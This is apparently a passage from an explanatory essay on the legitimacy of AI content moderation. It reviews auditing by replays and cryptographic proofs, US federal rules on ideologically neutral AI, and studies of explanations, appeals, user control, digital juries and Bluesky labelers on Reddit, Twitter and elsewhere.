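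Random replays are much worse at finding special treatment. If the platform exempted only its owner, and the owner wrote one post in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 replays for the same chance of finding it. Checking the owner's posts directly would work better. A replay can also give a different verdict on a borderline post without any special treatment, because small numerical differences between machines sometimes move a score across the threshold.

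Cryptography offers a stronger check. The platform could publish a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and supply, with each verdict, a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it from that input. Anyone could verify the proof without seeing the weights, so this would also work for closed models. Producing such proofs for large models takes far more computing than producing the verdicts. The proofs also don't cover posts that the platform never submitted to the model. Without such proofs, a platform could let auditors inspect the system where it runs, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

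### Auditors for each side

Hardly any users will run these tests, so most will have to rely on auditors they trust. The Republican neighbor might accept the label on the ballot post if a Republican election lawyer or a conservative think tank had tested the model and found it fair. Democrats would trust different auditors. Auditors on both sides need the skill to test the model, and their findings have to reach and convince users who don't know the statistics.

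De Fine Licht's experiment gives this route some indirect support, because outside sources influenced how open a decision process seemed. Experience with fact-checkers is less encouraging, since many Republicans still thought they were biased after outside assessors began checking them. But that isn't a fair test of the idea, because the party had not chosen the assessors.

The claim that trusted auditors can make an AI adjudicator acceptable to the people it rules against is plausible but untested. The experiments on visas, Mechanical Turk qualifications and content moderators didn't test it, because they never told participants what someone from their own party had concluded after checking the system.

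Shared weights would at least narrow the argument between auditors. If each party's auditor ran the same weights on the same pairs, they should get the same results and could disagree only about which test of fairness matters. They would do better to choose the pairs, the policy and the statistical test together before seeing any results. Shared files helped academics and X's staff agree about coordinated raters, though that question was less partisan. An auditor who reports that the model is fair may also lose the trust of the side that sent them, because people can dismiss an auditor as a traitor more easily than they can check the arithmetic.

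### Washington's version of disclosure

The US government has made disclosure part of its own test for political bias in AI. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed in July, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not cover moderation on private platforms. Under the neutrality requirement, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". Vendors may meet the duty to be open about such judgments by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Read literally, the neutrality requirement therefore allows a slant that the vendor discloses, although the model must still be truthful.

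The White House budget office, the OMB, set out the details that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies to ask every vendor for:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- summary documents about the model, the system or the data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report biased answers.

Agencies that want more information can request the standing instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of the vendor's bias tests. The memo gives the example of "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which is close to the audit of 1,000 pairs. Like the order, the memo tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Agencies needn't apply the requirements to models they get under a free open-source license, but they should still check those models for bias before use.

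Under these rules an agency may see the results of a vendor's test without being able to repeat it on a fixed copy of the model. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Hickok, a researcher at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that the memo requires no independent evaluation. The public sees little of what vendors disclose, and users' complaints usually go to the vendor. Hickok's group was part of a coalition that told the OMB that Grok violated the order, citing its "white genocide" answers among others. Hickok writes that by March 2026 the administration had only expanded its use of Grok. Hickok adds that xAI acknowledged political bias in its document on Grok 4 but didn't explain in any detail what it had done about it, and that the document for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias".

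The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, went further in a draft contract clause published in June 2026. The draft let the government test a contractor's model for bias at any time, without warning and with its own benchmarks (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The government had to reveal those benchmarks only if it acted against the contractor over bias. Secret benchmarks stop vendors from training a model to pass them, but they also keep outsiders from checking whether the test is fair. The GSA issued its rules on October 1 (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). They took effect on October 19 with some changes that industry had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

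Under these arrangements, officials who answer to the president are the main judges of whether a model is neutral. Their approval may reassure some Republicans, but many Democrats probably won't be reassured, whatever the tests show. The pattern could reverse under a Democratic president.

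## Do explanations, appeals and a say in the rules do more than publication?

Explaining a decision to the people it goes against probably does more for perceived fairness than publishing the rules. Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed thought the removal was fairer if they got an explanation, and less fair if they had read the community's published rules. Appeals made no difference in the main experiment that tested them. Letting users influence the system raised trust in one experiment and perceived legitimacy in another, though the second involved no verdicts.

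An operator can offer explanations, appeals or a say in the rules without publishing its code. A platform could keep its classifier secret and still give the user who posted the spreadsheet a reason, an appeal and a way to send feedback.

### A reason for each removal

The volunteers who run Reddit's communities choose whether to explain why a post was removed, so researchers can compare users who got an explanation with users who didn't. In a sample of 32 million posts, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, 2019) found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over explanations from bots.

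Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found similar results in a newer study of about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts, described in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). Users broke the rules less often after moderators removed one of their posts, especially when the moderators explained why. They also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

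Fewer violations don't necessarily mean that users accept the rule. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who, Why, and How* that users who keep posting after an explanation may be following the norm or just finding a way around it. The user with the spreadsheet, for example, might post it again with the caption "Interesting" and never be flagged.

In a companion survey, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) contacted Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts, and 907 took part. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair and 24% agreed. In their written comments, 37% said they didn't understand why their post had been removed.

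The survey also allows a rough comparison between explanations and published rules, because many communities display their rules in a sidebar. The table shows how strongly each experience was associated with calling the removal fair, in standardized coefficients, where 0 means no relation.

| What the participant reported | Relation to calling the removal fair |
|---|---|
| Received an explanation | +0.38 |
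| The explanation told them something new | +0.20 |
| Noticed that the community had rules | +0.07 |
| Found the rules clear | +0.17 |
| Read the rules just before posting | −0.31 |

The last row is surprising, and the paper's abstract states the opposite, but the regression and the discussion of it both describe a negative relation. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that some rules are subjective or hard to follow, and that some people lose posts even though they complied. Someone who studied a platform's definition of "misleading", found nothing in it about missing context and then got a label for missing context has a better-informed grievance than someone who never read the rules and can assume they broke one.

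The figure for explanations is probably too high. About 42% of participants didn't know that moderators had removed their post until they received the survey invitation. So the comparison is partly between people who were given a reason and people who had only just learned of the removal, who had cause to be annoyed even if it was justified. The researchers did not control for this when they estimated the effect of explanations.

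Among people who did get an explanation, it made no difference whether it came as a comment or a private message, or whether they thought a bot or a person had sent it. Only new information mattered. The county clerk has already replied to the ballot post, so a label that repeats that reply tells the user nothing new, and the user has already decided not to believe it.

Zhou and colleagues looked at bots and people again with far more data, 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They gave each moderated user two probabilities. One was for self-censorship, meaning an unusually steep drop in posting, and the other for resistance, meaning an unusually high rate of further removals. Compliance is what remains:

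compliance = (1 − chance of self-censorship) × (1 − chance of resistance)

A user with a 30% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second scores 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. Users moderated by bots scored highest on compliance and lowest on self-censorship. Users who heard from a shared "modteam" account were the most likely to go quiet. The researchers identified bots by their usernames. Bots may also get simpler cases, which could explain some of the difference.

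Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. This pattern appeared mainly for formatting mistakes and for harmful or illegal content, so it is unclear where a misleading election post would fall.

A user who is furious about a removal and thinks the moderators have no right to decide anything still counts as compliant if they go on posting about other subjects, so the compliance score doesn't necessarily reflect whether users see the moderators as legitimate.

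### Treating rule-breakers fairly

In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) worked with Twitter to test the theory of fair procedures. They invited users in English-speaking countries to take a survey if Twitter had found, within the last 30 days, that they had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm. Twitter had made these users acknowledge the violation and delete the post themselves. Of the 186,405 who saw the invitation, 10,487 started the survey. The researchers then checked Twitter's records for the next 90 days.

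Participants rated seven aspects of how Twitter had treated them, such as whether it had explained its decision and considered their point of view. They also said whether the process was fair overall and whether they agreed with the decision. Overall fairness was more strongly associated with the seven aspects (0.52) than with agreement (0.35). Among the individual aspects, feeling respected had the strongest correlation (0.64), followed by understanding the reason (0.61). Being able to give their point of view had the weakest (0.42), compared with 0.55 for feeling that Twitter had considered it.

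This seems to contradict the Swedish experiments and the 2022 study of moderators by Pan and colleagues, where the outcome mattered more than the procedure, but the studies predicted different things. Katsaros and colleagues predicted whether people thought the process was fair, and people's ratings of the process unsurprisingly predicted that. The Swedish researchers predicted whether people accepted the decision.

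People who thought the process was fair were slightly less likely to break the rules again. About 22% of participants reoffended within 90 days, and a one-standard-deviation rise in perceived fairness was associated with a drop of about 2 percentage points (the estimated coefficient of −0.05 times 0.41, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a 22% rate). The whole model explained 3% of the variation in reoffending, and past violations predicted it better than perceived fairness did.

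The survey can't show cause and effect, as its authors acknowledge, but they cite an earlier study by Tom Tyler and others that comes closer. Among users whose posts Facebook had taken down, some were randomly chosen to receive a message stressing the fairness of the site's procedures. They went on to post less rule-breaking content than users who got no message. The procedures themselves didn't change, so the message resembles the empty assurance in the German letters, which also worked.

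Twitter's rules were public all this time, but the survey shows that publishing rules doesn't ensure that people know them. A quarter of participants said Twitter had no rules about behavior or weren't sure, even though it had just told them that they had broken its rules. Among those who knew it had rules, 30% said they had read them completely. A third of all participants said they had posted the offending tweet because they thought it was appropriate.

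Katsaros and colleagues also give a reason to expect less from fair treatment when the public is divided. If fair treatment matters as a sign of standing in a group, as Lind and Tyler argued, it only works when people see the authority as part of their group. When people deal with outsiders, they care more about the outcome. A Republican who thinks the platform belongs to the other side may get little from a courteous notice. The survey also found that people who cared more about speaking freely were more likely to reoffend. This association was about as strong as the one with fairness, and a platform has much less control over its users' values than over the wording of its notices.

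### Appeals

An appeal gives the loser a hearing, which publication doesn't. In the 1990 work-target experiment, a hearing held after the decision, too late to change it, still made the procedure seem fairer, so one might expect appeals to help on social media too.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment in which participants faced an unfavorable decision by an algorithm that moderated social media content. The researchers varied whether and how participants could appeal. Participants who were offered any form of appeal did not see the decision as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control, than those who had no appeal.

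The appeals that people wrote suggest why. Many contested the decision itself. Others objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation or the inconsistency of the whole system. An appeal process can reverse a wrong decision about one post, but it can't give people who object to a machine judging posts the change they want in who decides.

People may also doubt that anyone reads their appeal. In the interviews for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), one participant complained that when you click TikTok's appeal button, "what happens after that, you don't know."

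People generally want a human to review an algorithm's decision. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that this is because human reviewers seem easier to influence, and so offer a better chance of a favorable result. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives preferred human reviewers more strongly. Thibaut and Walker explained the value of voice in the same way. If this explanation is right, being able to appeal loses much of its value to people once the reviewer rejects their appeal.

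It also fits the Reddit results better than it first seems. Users apparently don't mind a bot telling them why their post was removed, because they have nothing to argue about, but they want a person when they have something to dispute.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions and allow appeals. A platform that restricts a user's post must send the user a *statement of reasons* that sets out the facts, the law or rule it relied on, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The user can then complain to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by automation alone. After that, the user can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, though its decisions don't bind the platform.

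People who reported a post can use the same route if the platform leaves it up. If the county were in Europe, either side could appeal over the ballot post, so the law is unusually even-handed about who can contest a decision. A "misleading" label alone might not trigger these duties, because they apply to restrictions such as removing a post or reducing its reach.

Platforms also send copies of their statements to a public database, so anyone can search the explanations given to individual people. The database doesn't include the posts themselves, so a researcher can count how often a platform invoked a rule but can't check whether it was right to.

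The number of decisions that dispute bodies reverse is a poor measure of whether users accept the outcomes. If a body hears 1,000 disputes and sides with the user in 500, the informative group is the other 500, who had a reason, an internal review and an independent hearing, and still lost. To learn whether the hearing changed how they saw the platform, researchers would have to survey them alongside similar users who lost and never appealed. Users who take a case that far are likely to be the most aggrieved, so the comparison would have to account for that.

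### Telling the machine it is wrong

Some designs let users influence the system's rules or judgments in general, not just one decision. In Molina and Sundar's study of interactive transparency, *When AI moderates online content* (2022), giving feedback increased users' sense of agency, which raised their trust in the algorithm. Users trusted AI moderators as much as human ones, but their trust depended on which assumption about machines came to mind when they learned that an AI was moderating.

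Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency*, tested the effects of explanations and user control separately. They showed 240 people a fictional short-video platform. Some versions explained why the platform recommended a video, some let users adjust the recommendations, some did both and some did neither. Explanations and controls each raised perceived transparency, legitimacy and satisfaction.

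The gains depended on *algorithmic literacy*, meaning how well a person understands such systems. Literacy made a significant difference only when the platform offered at least one of the two features. The researchers warn of a new digital divide, in which transparency benefits some users more than others. The study split 240 people into eight groups of about 30, which are too small to reliably detect anything but large differences, so the exact pattern needs to be replicated.

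This is one of the few experiments on openness that explicitly measured legitimacy, but its platform recommended videos and did not judge them. Users could scroll past a recommendation they disliked, and none of them had lost a dispute or had a claim about an election at stake. Control also means something different there, since users who adjust their own feeds affect only themselves. If the user who posted the spreadsheet could adjust the classifier's threshold for everyone, many people in the county would object.

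Some group has to exercise shared control. Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization*, tested juries like the ones that did well in surveys. For two weeks, liberal and conservative participants read feeds of political posts, some moderated by Reddit's appointed moderators and the rest by juries of other participants.

Liberal and conservative jurors alike thought the system was fair, felt that it valued their individual voices and were satisfied with its verdicts. But conservative jurors saw it as a less legitimate use of a platform's power than liberal jurors did. So people can have a say, approve of how the group used it and still doubt that the platform should run such a system. A question about fairness alone would have missed this difference.

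The people who only read the feeds perceived the content similarly under both systems. Their polarization hardly changed either, apart from one small effect on their willingness to mix socially with the other party. Having a say seems to matter mostly to those who have it, and on a large platform they will be a small fraction of users.

### Choosing the moderator

A platform can avoid the problem of the losing side by letting people pick their own judge. Since March 2024, Bluesky has let anyone run a *labeler*, a service that attaches labels to posts or accounts. Users choose which labelers to subscribe to and whether each label hides the post, shows a warning or does nothing. Bluesky's own moderation still applies to everyone.

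Under this system, a reader who trusts a conservative fact-checking group would see that group's label on the ballot post, or no label, while a neighbor who trusts the county's newspaper would see "misleading". A labeler could use a secret model and still have the consent of everyone who sees its labels, because they asked for them. That consent is stronger than any perceived legitimacy a survey can measure.

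Subscribers can also easily leave after the first verdict they dislike, so a labeler seldom has to pass Gibson's test of legitimacy. Judging by the experiments on fact-checking bots and warning labels, most partisans would probably subscribe to labelers on their own side, and many people who distrust fact-checkers would avoid labelers run by them.

The person who wrote the post still loses out. The user with the spreadsheet can't stop other people from subscribing to a labeler that calls the post misleading, and never agreed to that labeler's authority. Nobody appears to have studied how people on Bluesky feel about labels from services they would never have chosen. They might be less angry than on a platform with one judge, because the label reaches only people who wanted it, or they might be just as angry if the labeler becomes popular.

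### What researchers asked the losers

Set beside the experiment on publication, these studies differ in who had lost and in what the researchers measured.

| What the operator offered | Study | Had participants lost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published account of the algorithm | Wang and colleagues | Yes, workers who failed a test | No gain in fairness |
| An explanation | Jhaver and colleagues | Yes, users with removed posts | Higher fairness, but no random assignment |
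| Fair treatment | Katsaros and colleagues | Yes, users who had to delete a post | Slightly fewer later violations |
| An appeal | Vaccaro and colleagues | Yes | No gain in fairness, accountability, trust or control |
| Explanation and control | Moon and colleagues | No | Higher legitimacy |
| A seat on a jury | Micek and Solovey | No, they were the judges | Fair to both sides, less legitimate to conservatives |

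The studies of people who had lost a decision measured perceived fairness, trust or control, or recorded what people did next. The two studies that measured legitimacy included no one who had lost. So reasons rank above publication and appeals for perceived fairness, but that ranking may not hold for whether people accept the decision-maker's right to decide.

The Twitter survey comes closest to filling the gap, because it asked people separately whether they agreed with the decision and whether the process was fair. Some of its 10,487 participants probably thought Twitter was wrong about their tweet but handled it fairly, as the Republican neighbor would if procedure could win them over. The main analysis gives averages across all participants, so it doesn't show how many held both views. The survey also didn't ask whether Twitter should be the one to decide.
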